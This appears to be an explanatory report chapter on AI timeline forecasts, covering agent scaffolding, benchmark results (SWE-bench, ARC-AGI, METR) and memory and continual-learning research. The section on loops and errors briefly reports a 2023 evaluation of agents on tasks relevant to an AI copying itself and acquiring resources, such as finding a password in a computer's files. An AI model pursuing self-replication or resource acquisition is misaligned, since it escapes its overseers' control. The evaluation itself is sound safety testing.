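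*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers have the best view of what is coming, and may have used models months before the public does. They also have the most to gain from being believed, since their employers raise money on the promise of powerful AI. And people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to take a job at these companies. With so few interviews, it isn't possible to say whether inside knowledge, financial interest or the choice of employer accounts for the difference.

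Academics have incentives too. AI researchers got a bad reputation for overpromising before the "AI winters", when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how the research community then became much more cautious and came to value rigorous results over predictions. A professor who wrongly predicts 2060 will probably be less embarrassed than one who wrongly predicts 2027.

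The truth isn't necessarily halfway between the two groups' forecasts, since their biases may differ in size. Having a stake in AI doesn't determine someone's forecast either, since Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both have one and gave different dates.

### How a small disagreement can become a long one

Medians can be far apart even when people answer the same question and agree about almost everything. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of $w$ that the current path (larger language models with more training and better software around them) will be enough to reach human-level AI. If it is enough, she thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. If it isn't, she thinks arrival is equally likely at any time from 2030 to 2080.

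Her probability that human-level AI will have arrived by time $t$ is then

$$F(t) = \begin{cases} w\,\dfrac{t-2025}{5} & \text{for } 2025 \le t \le 2030,\\[2ex] w + (1-w)\,\dfrac{t-2030}{50} & \text{for } 2030 < t \le 2080. \end{cases}$$

The median $m$ is the time at which $F$ reaches one half. If $w$ is at least 0.5, that happens in the first period, and otherwise it happens in the second:

$$m = 2025 + \frac{2.5}{w} \quad (w \ge 0.5), \qquad m = 2030 + 50\,\frac{0.5-w}{1-w} \quad (w < 0.5).$$

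If $w = 0.4$, she puts 40% of her probability on dates up to 2030 and needs another 10 percentage points to reach the median. The remaining 60 points are spread evenly over the following 50 years, so 10 points take a sixth of that time, or a little over eight years, which puts her median in 2038.

| Chance that the current path is enough ($w$) | Chance of arrival by 2030 | 25% date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
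| 0.6 | 60% | 2027 | 2029 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2027 | 2030 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 2028 | 2038 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 2029 | 2044 |

Lowering $w$ from 0.6 to 0.5 moves the median by less than a year, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it by more than eight. The second shift is larger because it takes the median past 2030, into a longer period in which each year carries very little probability. The 25% date moves only about two years across the table.

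So a modest difference in one judgment can separate a short median from a long one. Suppose two forecasters agree about what happens if the current path works and what happens if it doesn't, but one puts $w$ at 0.6 and the other at 0.4. Neither is close to certain that the path will work, but the first would report a median of 2029 and the second 2038. They would probably take opposite sides in a debate about timelines.

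None of the forecasters in the 2023 debate reasoned from a model this simple, but it gives a sense of how far apart they were. Ajeya Cotra's median of 2036 corresponds to a $w$ of about 0.43, and raising that to 0.6 would have moved her median to 2029. The model can't produce Ege Erdil's median of 2063, since even someone who gave the current path no chance would have a median of 2055. Erdil, who doubted forecasts based on computing power, must also have expected the longer route to take more time than the model allows.

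## Why did software built around language models suggest that human-level reasoning was near?

Anyone who thought the current path would probably lead to human-level reasoning had to explain how language models would overcome some obvious weaknesses. The models of 2023 wrote fluent answers, but on their own they couldn't keep working towards a goal for an afternoon, look up a missing fact or run a program to see whether it worked. Scaffolding, the software built around a model, seemed to offer an easy way to add these abilities, since a single programmer could write a basic version without training a new model.

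### A small task, step by step

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows the step in which an agent repairs a bug in a program that finds whole-number solutions to equations. The program sorts equations into types, and one of its rules accepts any equation of degree above three whose coefficients are all 1, without checking that the powers match. The steps described here before and after the repair follow the pattern reported there for most successful runs.

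The scaffolding places the bug report, which is the goal, in the model's context window, along with instructions and a list of commands. The model then writes a short plan (reproduce the bug, then look for the code responsible) and a tool call, in this case a command to run a small test program. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the output, called the observation, to the context window.

A few searches bring up the faulty rule at lines 404 to 407. The model writes that the code needs to make sure all the powers are the same, and supplies replacement lines. Before saving the edit, the scaffolding checks it with a linter, a program that catches errors such as a missing bracket. If the linter finds a serious error, the scaffolding discards the edit and sends the model a description of the error with a prompt to revise. Once an edit passes this check, the model runs its test program again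 and, if the bug is still there, makes another edit.

Scaffolding changes only the text in the model's context window, not the neural network itself, so it helps only as far as the model uses that text well.

### The systems of 2023

AutoGPT made this kind of loop famous. It gave GPT-4 access to the internet and prompted it to break a goal into subtasks, rank them, save them and carry them out. In April 2023 it was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023).

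*Reflexion* (2023) added a way for models to learn from failure. After an unsuccessful attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the scaffolding adds it to the context for the next attempt. After 12 rounds, the success rate on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, was 22 percentage points higher than that of strong existing methods. The gain was 20% on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and up to 11% on HumanEval, a benchmark of Python exercises.

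Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, addressed a different weakness, which is that a model writes from left to right, so a bad first step can ruin everything after it. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), but many first steps make 24 impossible to reach. Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several next steps, judge how promising each one is, continue from the best and go back when a line fails. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this takes over 100 times as much computation as a single chain of thought.

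The agent in *Voyager* (2023) played the video game *Minecraft*. The scaffolding kept giving it new tasks suited to what it could already do. The agent saved code that worked to a library, where later programs could call it. It could also use the library for unfamiliar tasks in a new *Minecraft* world. To many people this looked like a machine that kept getting better through practice, even though its neural network stayed the same.

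### Seth Herd's argument

Seth Herd, who in December 2024 expected AI that acts and learns on its own within five years, had begun making the case for scaffolding in 2023, when AutoGPT was new. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models already do almost every short task better than people, as long as someone can describe the task in words.
2. What they mainly lack is the ability to direct their own work (set subgoals, notice failure, change approach), a memory for past events, and a way of deciding what to learn.
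3. Software around the model can supply these abilities fairly easily.
4. The added abilities strengthen one another.
5. The distance to human-level AI is therefore smaller than it looks, and it would be a mistake to rule out a very short timeline.

Herd gave the example of an agent that tries to order a hairbrush online and fails. Another call to the model could identify which step failed. If it was the checkout, the scaffolding could search the agent's records for orders on similar websites. If the agent never found a hairbrush, the records might show that shops list it under another name. Self-direction makes the memory search more precise, and the results help the agent choose a better next attempt.

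Herd expected practical obstacles, and in 2023 he allowed that continued work on large models might overtake the approach. But he didn't think AGI required a breakthrough. He also pointed out that scaffolding is cheap to experiment with, so individuals and small firms could add to progress that otherwise depended on a few rich companies.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that the abilities strengthen one another. A long list of missing abilities means a long wait if each addition gives a fixed, modest improvement, but progress could be sudden if each one multiplies the value of the others. However, a weakness in one ability can also make another harmful. An agent that misjudges why it failed will save the wrong lesson, and if it has a good memory, it will recall that lesson every time the problem recurs.

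### How large were the gains?

Davidson and colleagues tried to put very different improvements on one scale. They asked how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same result without the improvement. Suppose a model with training computation $C$ scores $p^*$ on a test once it has the improvement, and an ordinary model would need training computation $C'$ to score $p^*$. The compute-equivalent gain is then

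$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Many of these figures are lower bounds because they come from published results rather than new experiments. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outscored GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain from using tools was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

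| Technique | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running it, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model reasons step by step | Over 9 on many tests | About 10 times |
| Toolformer | Training in the use of five tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Verification | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
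| LATS, an agent | Tree search, feedback from running code, and reflection on failures | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| Tree of Thoughts | Search over lines of reasoning | Not enough data | About 100 times |

Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain above five. Any extra training they needed usually cost less than 1% of the original training, which supports Herd's point about low cost. But a gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training, because more training tends to improve performance on everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Toolformer also had a translation system, but showed no significant improvement at translation.

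The figures also don't show what happens when someone combines several techniques, which Herd's argument depends on. In one case that looks encouraging, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of over 67 on mathematics tests, and adding a majority vote among several answers raised it to over 2,000 on two of them. But both numbers are lower bounds, so they can't show whether the two techniques reinforced each other or simply added up, and Davidson and colleagues left that question open.

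SWE-agent provided a cleaner test because Yang and colleagues could change the scaffolding while keeping the same model. They used SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. An agent solves a problem if the project's tests pass after its changes. On a subset of 300, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% when it was given files picked out by a search program and had to write its fix without running any code. It solved 11% when it worked in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18% when the loop used commands designed for it. The average cost per solved problem rose from $0.13 without the loop to $1.67 with the loop and the custom commands.

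The experiments with the interface also showed that added abilities don't always help one another. One version let the agent page through search results one at a time, as a person would. It solved 12% of the problems, compared with 15.7% with no special search tools, because it tended to look at every result until it ran out of money or room in its context window.

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who took one set of these puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when simply asked for the answers, got 5% of a partly secret set and 9% of a public set right. These scores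 are hard to reconcile with Herd's claim that models already beat people at nearly every short task.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, got 43% and 42% on the same two sets with the same model. He had GPT-4o write many short Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. His software ran every program on the example pairs, kept those that came closest and had GPT-4o debug the most promising failures. ARC Prize, which runs the competition, puts the number of programs at 2,048 per puzzle.

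Software had apparently made a model that failed at abstract reasoning fairly good at it. But the method only works because the example pairs show at once whether a program is right, and most problems at work don't come with such a check. The number of programs needed also rises steeply with the score. Chollet and colleagues estimated that reaching 85% would take about 100 million programs per puzzle, nearly 50,000 times as many as reaching 43% did. They also noted that brute-force search over simple grid operations, without a language model, had scored around 40%. GPT-4o may therefore have contributed less reasoning to the 43% than it seems.

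### Loops, errors and retries

Early agents were much less impressive in practice. AutoGPT often got stuck repeating itself or wandered away from its goal. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of four agents on tasks relevant to an AI copying itself and acquiring resources. The agents could generally find a password in a computer's files, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet.

A common explanation was that errors compound. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time. On this view, agents would need to be almost perfectly reliable before anyone could trust them with long tasks, and that might take many years.

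Herd replied that people aren't nearly that reliable either. They get through long projects because they keep checking their work and fixing what has gone wrong. The arithmetic supports him. If an agent makes a mistake with probability $e$ at each step, and notices and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes, its chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$\bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, an agent that makes just as many mistakes but repairs half of them succeeds 61% of the time instead of 37%, and one that repairs nine in ten succeeds 90% of the time.

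So the reply is right about what matters, but it doesn't explain how an agent gets a high value of $c$. Software can raise $c$ somewhat. SWE-agent's linter, for example, increased the share of problems solved from 15% to 18%. But Yang and colleagues also found that an attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, which fell to 57.2% after one failed try. Some of that drop must occur because hard edits are more likely to fail the first time. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo corrected its mistakes far less dependably than Herd's comparison with people requires.

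Better recovery would not have solved most of the agent's problems. Yang and colleagues had another model sort the failed runs by cause, and about 23% involved a string of failed edits. In 52%, the agent produced a working edit that didn't fix the problem, or fixed too narrow a version of it. A linter can't catch these mistakes, because the agent has misunderstood what the code should do.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) raised a more basic doubt by comparing three well-known agents, Reflexion, LATS and the debugging system LDB, with much simpler methods on HumanEval's 164 programming exercises. One method just asked GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests. Another, called "warming", did the same but made the model's choice of words slightly more random each time. A third started with a cheap model and moved to a more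 expensive one after each failure.

None of the elaborate agents was significantly more accurate than the warming baseline. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more to run, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with any of these baselines on HumanEval, so the gains that readers had credited to reflection and planning might have come from having several tries.

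Davidson and colleagues had also used HumanEval to calculate a compute-equivalent gain of over 10 for LATS, comparing LATS using GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 answering directly. The gain was real, but a large part of it could have come from simply letting a model try repeatedly and keeping a program that passes.

Kapoor and colleagues' results count against elaborate additions to the scaffolding more than against the basic loop, since asking again after a failed test is already a loop with a check. The researchers also thought planning and reflection might help on harder work such as SWE-bench, where an agent can't get far by guessing a whole solution at once.

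### Better models or better software?

Agents improved greatly over the next two years. One can find out why by testing different models with the same simple scaffolding, or different scaffolding with the same model.

*mini-swe-agent*, a newer agent from the team that built SWE-bench and SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines of Python. It uses only an ordinary command line, without the special commands the team designed in 2024. SWE-bench now has a separate ranking in which every model runs in mini-swe-agent, so that differences in score reflect the models. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, the agent solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had screened.

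The closest figure from 2024 is GPT-4 Turbo's 11% with a command line. The size of the improvement since then is uncertain, because the two sets of problems differ and later models may have been trained on some of the bug reports and fixes, which are public. But the software is unlikely to explain the improvement, since it got simpler.

METR (2026) kept the model the same in each comparison and changed the scaffold, the software around it. METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own to measure how long a task AI can complete, and critics suspected that commercial coding products would do much better. One scaffold, ReAct, is a plain agent loop. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several more propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR compared ReAct with Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and Triframe with OpenAI's Codex,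 using GPT-5 in both. Each company had tuned its product for its own models.

To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR redrew its results at random many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR had tried Claude Code or Codex with three other models in 2025 and had seen no major improvement.

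These results may understate what the products can do, because they normally have a user who checks in on the work, and here they ran alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR also thought small changes to its setup might help the products moderately. It ruled out one explanation, that Claude Code's text budget was too small, because quadrupling the budget hardly changed the result.

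METR's results suggest that once a model has a decent loop, further engineering adds little on this kind of work. They don't show that a model could do these tasks without a loop, because METR compared good loops with one another. The model must also be able to use the loop. When METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons on a new set of tasks, it left out some of the oldest models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because they would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

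One of the failed runs also bears on Herd's point about correcting errors. Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. The scaffold had given it a plan and the chance to start again, but the model lacked the judgment to abandon the plan.

Elaborate software still improves results on some tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, checked a harness that the company Poetiq built for ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles. The harness has the model improve its answer repeatedly in response to feedback. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Like Greenblatt's method, it can use the examples in each puzzle to check whether an answer fits. Chollet and colleagues describe the harnesses they have seen so far as specific to one field,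 but they expect AI companies to build more general versions into their own systems.

Something like that had already happened to other kinds of scaffolding. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and ARC Prize likened its results to Greenblatt's. With both o1 and Greenblatt's method, accuracy rises steadily only if the computation spent on each problem grows exponentially. By then Herd, too, thought o1 had learned to manage its own thinking, a job he had expected scaffolding to do.

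So he was right that models could soon acquire much of the self-direction they lacked in 2023, at least for programming and other work that a computer can check. But most of the improvement seems to have come from training, as he had cautioned it might. That weakens the part of his case that relied on cheap experiments by small groups. A small group can write 100 lines of Python, but Davidson and colleagues put the cost of the computation used to train GPT-4 at around $50 million. A timeline based on this route depends heavily on how long a few companies can keep paying for better models.

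## Was memory the missing ability, and was it easy to add?

In December 2024 Seth Herd pointed out that o1 still had no episodic memory. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and using the model doesn't change them. A model could therefore solve a hard problem on Monday and retain nothing of it on Tuesday.

Developers have four quite different ways to give a system memory, and an ordinary job shows how they differ.

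### A clerk's second month

Imagine a clerk who pays a company's bills. In her first month she learns that any invoice over $5,000 needs a second signature. On her fifth day she pays a printing firm twice for the same job, because the second invoice has a slightly different number, and her manager has to get the money back. At the start of her second month the limit rises to $10,000. A few days later a cleaning company sends a $7,000 invoice whose number differs by one digit from that of an invoice she has already paid.

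To deal with it properly, she needs to know the new limit and remember the double payment. By now she may also glance at invoice numbers out of habit. Suppose an AI agent has the same job.

A longer context window lets the model read more of the record word for word. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the agent reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day, a window of one million tokens holds its last ten working days, which include the new limit but not the double payment. A bigger window would hold both, but it would also hold the old limit, and the model would have to notice that the new one had replaced it. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the window, so the agent might copy a good habit from its own earlier work, but only while those examples remain in the window.

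Retrieving records from a store avoids the limit on size. Software cuts the records into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the invoice arrives, the software finds the closest passages and copies them into the context window. The store could hold ten years of records. But a search based on a cleaning invoice will probably find other cleaning invoices, and it may miss the record the agent needs, a manager's email about a printing firm.

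An agent that writes and edits its own notes can solve that problem if it draws the right lesson. After the double payment it might write "before paying, look for earlier invoices with nearly the same number", and in the second month it can change $5,000 to $10,000 in its list of rules. If it wrote only that the printing firm sometimes bills twice, the note won't help with the cleaning company. The agent loses whatever it leaves out of its notes, unless the full record exists somewhere else.

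Changing the weights means training the model further on the month's records. Only this could build the clerk's habit into the model, so that it checks a nearly repeated number without a reminder in its context window. But a month of invoices is a small training set, and nobody can update a limit stored in the weights by editing one line. Training on new material can also damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, traces research on this problem back to 1989.

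*Continual Learning Exam* expresses the choice in a formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the weights after $n$ rounds of learning, $s_n$ is whatever the system has saved outside them, $e_n is new experience, and $U_n$ is the procedure that learns from it. Stored records and notes change only $s$. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a system is deployed, can in principle happen through $s$, $\theta$ or both. People still disagree about whether $s$ alone is enough.

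### What Herd argued and what he kept back

Herd considered episodic memory a less trivial problem than self-direction, but still "relatively easy to improve", because developers had so far put almost no effort into it. He argued that people usually master a long task by asking someone how to do it and remembering the answer, or by setting themselves questions and working out theories, rather than by trying it over and over. Both methods need a memory for particular events and some judgment about what is worth remembering. He thought language models already had the judgment, so better memory would let them carry out long tasks and direct their own learning. Selective further training, episodic memory or a very long context window with good access to its contents would each be enough, in his view, as a first step.

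He did not explain how to build the better memory. He wrote that convincing predictions are also blueprints, and he didn't want to speed up dangerous work, although he thought any competent team would find the same answer. That may have been a good reason to keep quiet, but it meant that he argued for why memory would matter and only asserted that it would be easy to add.

In the discussion that followed, he said that people he knew who were building chatbots had found stored memories useful straight away, until there were so many that searching them became slow.

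The person who had asked for the arguments wasn't convinced. He replied that improving on a poor memory system is much easier than making one that works in practice. Chain-of-thought prompting was a simple idea, yet it had taken about two years to get from the first papers on it to o1. Self-driving cars had looked imminent after a robot race in 2007 and were still, in his view, more or less in testing. Another commenter thought that driverless taxis basically worked by 2021 to 2024 and that legal liability had held them back, but even by that account the wait was at least 14 years.

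Herd then conceded that without breakthroughs in memory and learning, agents that could learn anything might need as much as three years to start doing substantial work, and would remain clumsier learners than people for a while. Part of the disagreement was about definitions, because he would call a system AGI once it could learn new things for itself, well before it could do 95% of remote jobs.

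### What memory systems could do by 2024

Park, O'Brien and colleagues' *Generative Agents* (2023) was the best-known example of retrieval at the time. It described a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with a written record of everything that had happened to it. To decide which events to copy into the context window, the software gave each one a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}.$$

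Each part ran from 0 to 1. A language model rated the event's importance, and relevance measured how similar the event was to the current situation. Recency fell by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the character had last recalled the event, to 0.89 after a day and 0.03 after a month. In the clerk's job, retrieving the double payment would depend almost entirely on its importance and relevance.

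The characters also drew general conclusions from their records and saved those too. When one of them planned a Valentine's Day party, word spread through the town, and five of the twelve characters she had invited came. That was impressive in 2023, but the simulation covered only two days, and the judges rated how believably the characters behaved, not how well they could do a job.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) left more decisions to the model. It treated the context window like a computer's working memory and an outside store like its disk. When the window was nearly full, the software warned the model, which could then save information, edit its notes or search what it had saved earlier. With MemGPT, GPT-4's accuracy on questions about earlier conversations rose from about a third to over 90%. The questions tested recall, though, and an agent can recall a conversation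 correctly without doing its next task any better.

Then context windows grew much longer. In February 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 could find a single planted fact more than 99% of the time in text of up to ten million tokens. At 100,000 tokens a day, ten million tokens would cover five months of the clerk's work. If the model did as well in ordinary use, a developer might not need a separate memory system.

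Hsieh, Sun and colleagues tested this more strictly in *RULER* (2024). Finding one odd sentence is easy, so they also hid several facts among decoys, had models trace chains of variables that referred to each other, and asked for the most common words in a long list. They called a length usable if the model scored at least 85.6%, the score of an older, weaker model on 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. GPT-4, which had an advertised window of 128,000 tokens, passed up to 64,000.

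Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at every length tried, but the longest was 128,000 tokens, a little over one day of the clerk's work, so the result is almost no evidence about five months of it. The problem had shrunk but not disappeared two years later, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) noted that a fuller context window can slightly impair performance.

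### How much memory helped within a task

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%.

In July 2026, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old text, used compaction, in which the system summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3%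 to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers found an even larger effect two months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's next flagship model on a partly secret set of games, at several settings for how much the model reasons. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations.

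| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Across the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

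So a system can lose more than a third of its score through poor handling of its recent history. It is less clear which feature made the difference. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still added 61 points. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must therefore matter a lot. The effect also extends beyond OpenAI's models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

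Improvements to the model also mattered. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, where both models had to rely on notes, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra's notes were unusually good. ARC Prize describes a compact shorthand that Astra made up for each game to track objects, rules and unfinished plans.

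METR found that commercial coding products did no better than its own plain agent loop. This may seem to conflict with the results above, but both could be explained if removing something a model has learned to rely on hurts performance a lot, while adding components to a loop that already works helps little. OpenAI trains its models to reason in private and keeps that reasoning in the conversation, so the Standard harness put them in a situation they had not been trained for.

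Herd was largely right, then, about memory within a task. Someone who had watched Claude play a Pokémon game replied to him that it seemed overqualified for the game but kept forgetting what it had done a few minutes earlier, and asked how hard that could be to fix. It turned out not to be very hard. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. The best agents also now complete much longer tasks than those of 2023 did, and none of this required changing a model's weights during a task.

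ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure lasting learning. The people who provided the human baseline attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so each game contains roughly what a person can work out in ten minutes. Astra's notes and summaries helped it within a game, but the scores don't show whether anything it worked out in one game helped with another, or whether it would have remembered the lesson a month later. If Astra were the clerk, it could handle a puzzling invoice from start to finish without losing its place, but it might handle the next one as if it had never seen an invoice before. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

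### Whether experience carries over to later work

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) treated lasting memory as a separate requirement. They defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scored systems on ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. Their tests of long-term memory storage include remembering a film from last weekend and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week.

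GPT-4 scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, released two and a half years later, scored 57%. Reasoning scores rose from 0 to 7 points out of 10 between the two models, but both models scored zero on memory storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows as a workaround for missing storage that takes too much computation and becomes unwieldy when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. They also see retrieval as a workaround, because it finds facts but can't replace a memory that grows with experience. Someone who accepts this won't be very impressed by better notes or search. An employer might reasonably answer that if the agent formats the balance sheet correctly, it doesn't matter where the standard was kept. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system with no storage at all could still score 90%, which makes the gap look small. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this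 and say that such a system would be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only those two models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects the later GPT-5.4 to do better inside an agent harness, especially on memory, but this is his judgment rather than a test result.

Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents get better at a line of work by doing it. Knowing this is more useful for forecasting when AI can do a job than knowing whether agents can recall last weekend's film.

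*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives agents sequences of related problems in six fields. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscured table names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that learns such quirks early needs fewer searches later. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, much as the clerk's limit changes in her second month.

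Each system ran once with its history and once with a fresh start for every problem. If $r_{\text{history}}$ and $r_{\text{fresh}}$ are its average scores in the two conditions and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, its gain is

$$\frac{r_{\text{history}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 55 with its history has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 points out of a possible 60. The best system's gain was about 25%.

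| How the system kept its experience | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Automatic retrieval (Mem0) | Not listed | 20.2% |
| Notes the model wrote itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | Not listed | 8.6% |
| Commercial coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the context window beats dedicated memory systems. Their figures narrowly support this for notes, where the margins of error nearly overlap for both models. With GPT-5.4, keeping everything only ties with retrieval. Its advantage may also depend on the length of the test, which had tens of problems per sequence. After a few months on the job, an agent would have too much history to fit in any context window, and it would need one of the methods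 that did worse here.

Asawa and colleagues describe agents that formed a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback had shown that it was wrong. In a set of problems about disease studies, no system learned much, apparently because they relied on misleading correlations in the data. More memory capacity wouldn't fix these failures, since an agent with a perfect record of its experience could still make the same mistakes. This is a problem for Herd's argument, which assumed that models already had the judgment to decide what was worth learning.

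Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, found a more encouraging but limited effect. Their agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning problems, most with a 30-minute limit. Some kept the same session and files throughout, and others started afresh on each problem. A quarter of the way into a problem, the agents that had kept their earlier work led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead.

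Experience therefore saved time without reliably producing better work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached a first working solution about nine minutes sooner, a large part of the 30 minutes. Perhaps newcomers caught up because the problems were easy, and would have stayed behind on harder ones. But when Qin and colleagues gave agents relevant lessons from earlier problems, shuffled lessons or none, the relevant lessons changed how the agents began and searched without consistently improving the final result.

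Most of the comparisons ran only once. When Qin and colleagues repeated theirs three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, the efficiency measure varied by up to 7.1 points. The average gains of about 21 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 look reliable by comparison, but much of the 3.0 to 7.5 points gained on average by the other three agents could be due to chance.

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, has five linked assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. Agents kept their saved notes and skills throughout. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

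The first figure makes the agent look worse than it was, because one failure closes off everything after it. If an agent has the same chance $p$ of passing every assignment it reaches, the expected share it passes is

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}.$$

A share of 47.7% corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.76. An agent with that $p$ would complete all five assignments in about 26% of tasks, which is close to the actual figure. So the agent probably passed about three in four of the assignments it attempted, and there is no sign that it did better on later ones. Later assignments may have been harder, which would hide some learning. Since every system kept its saved state, we also can't tell from these scores how much an agent learned while working and how much it could already do at the start.

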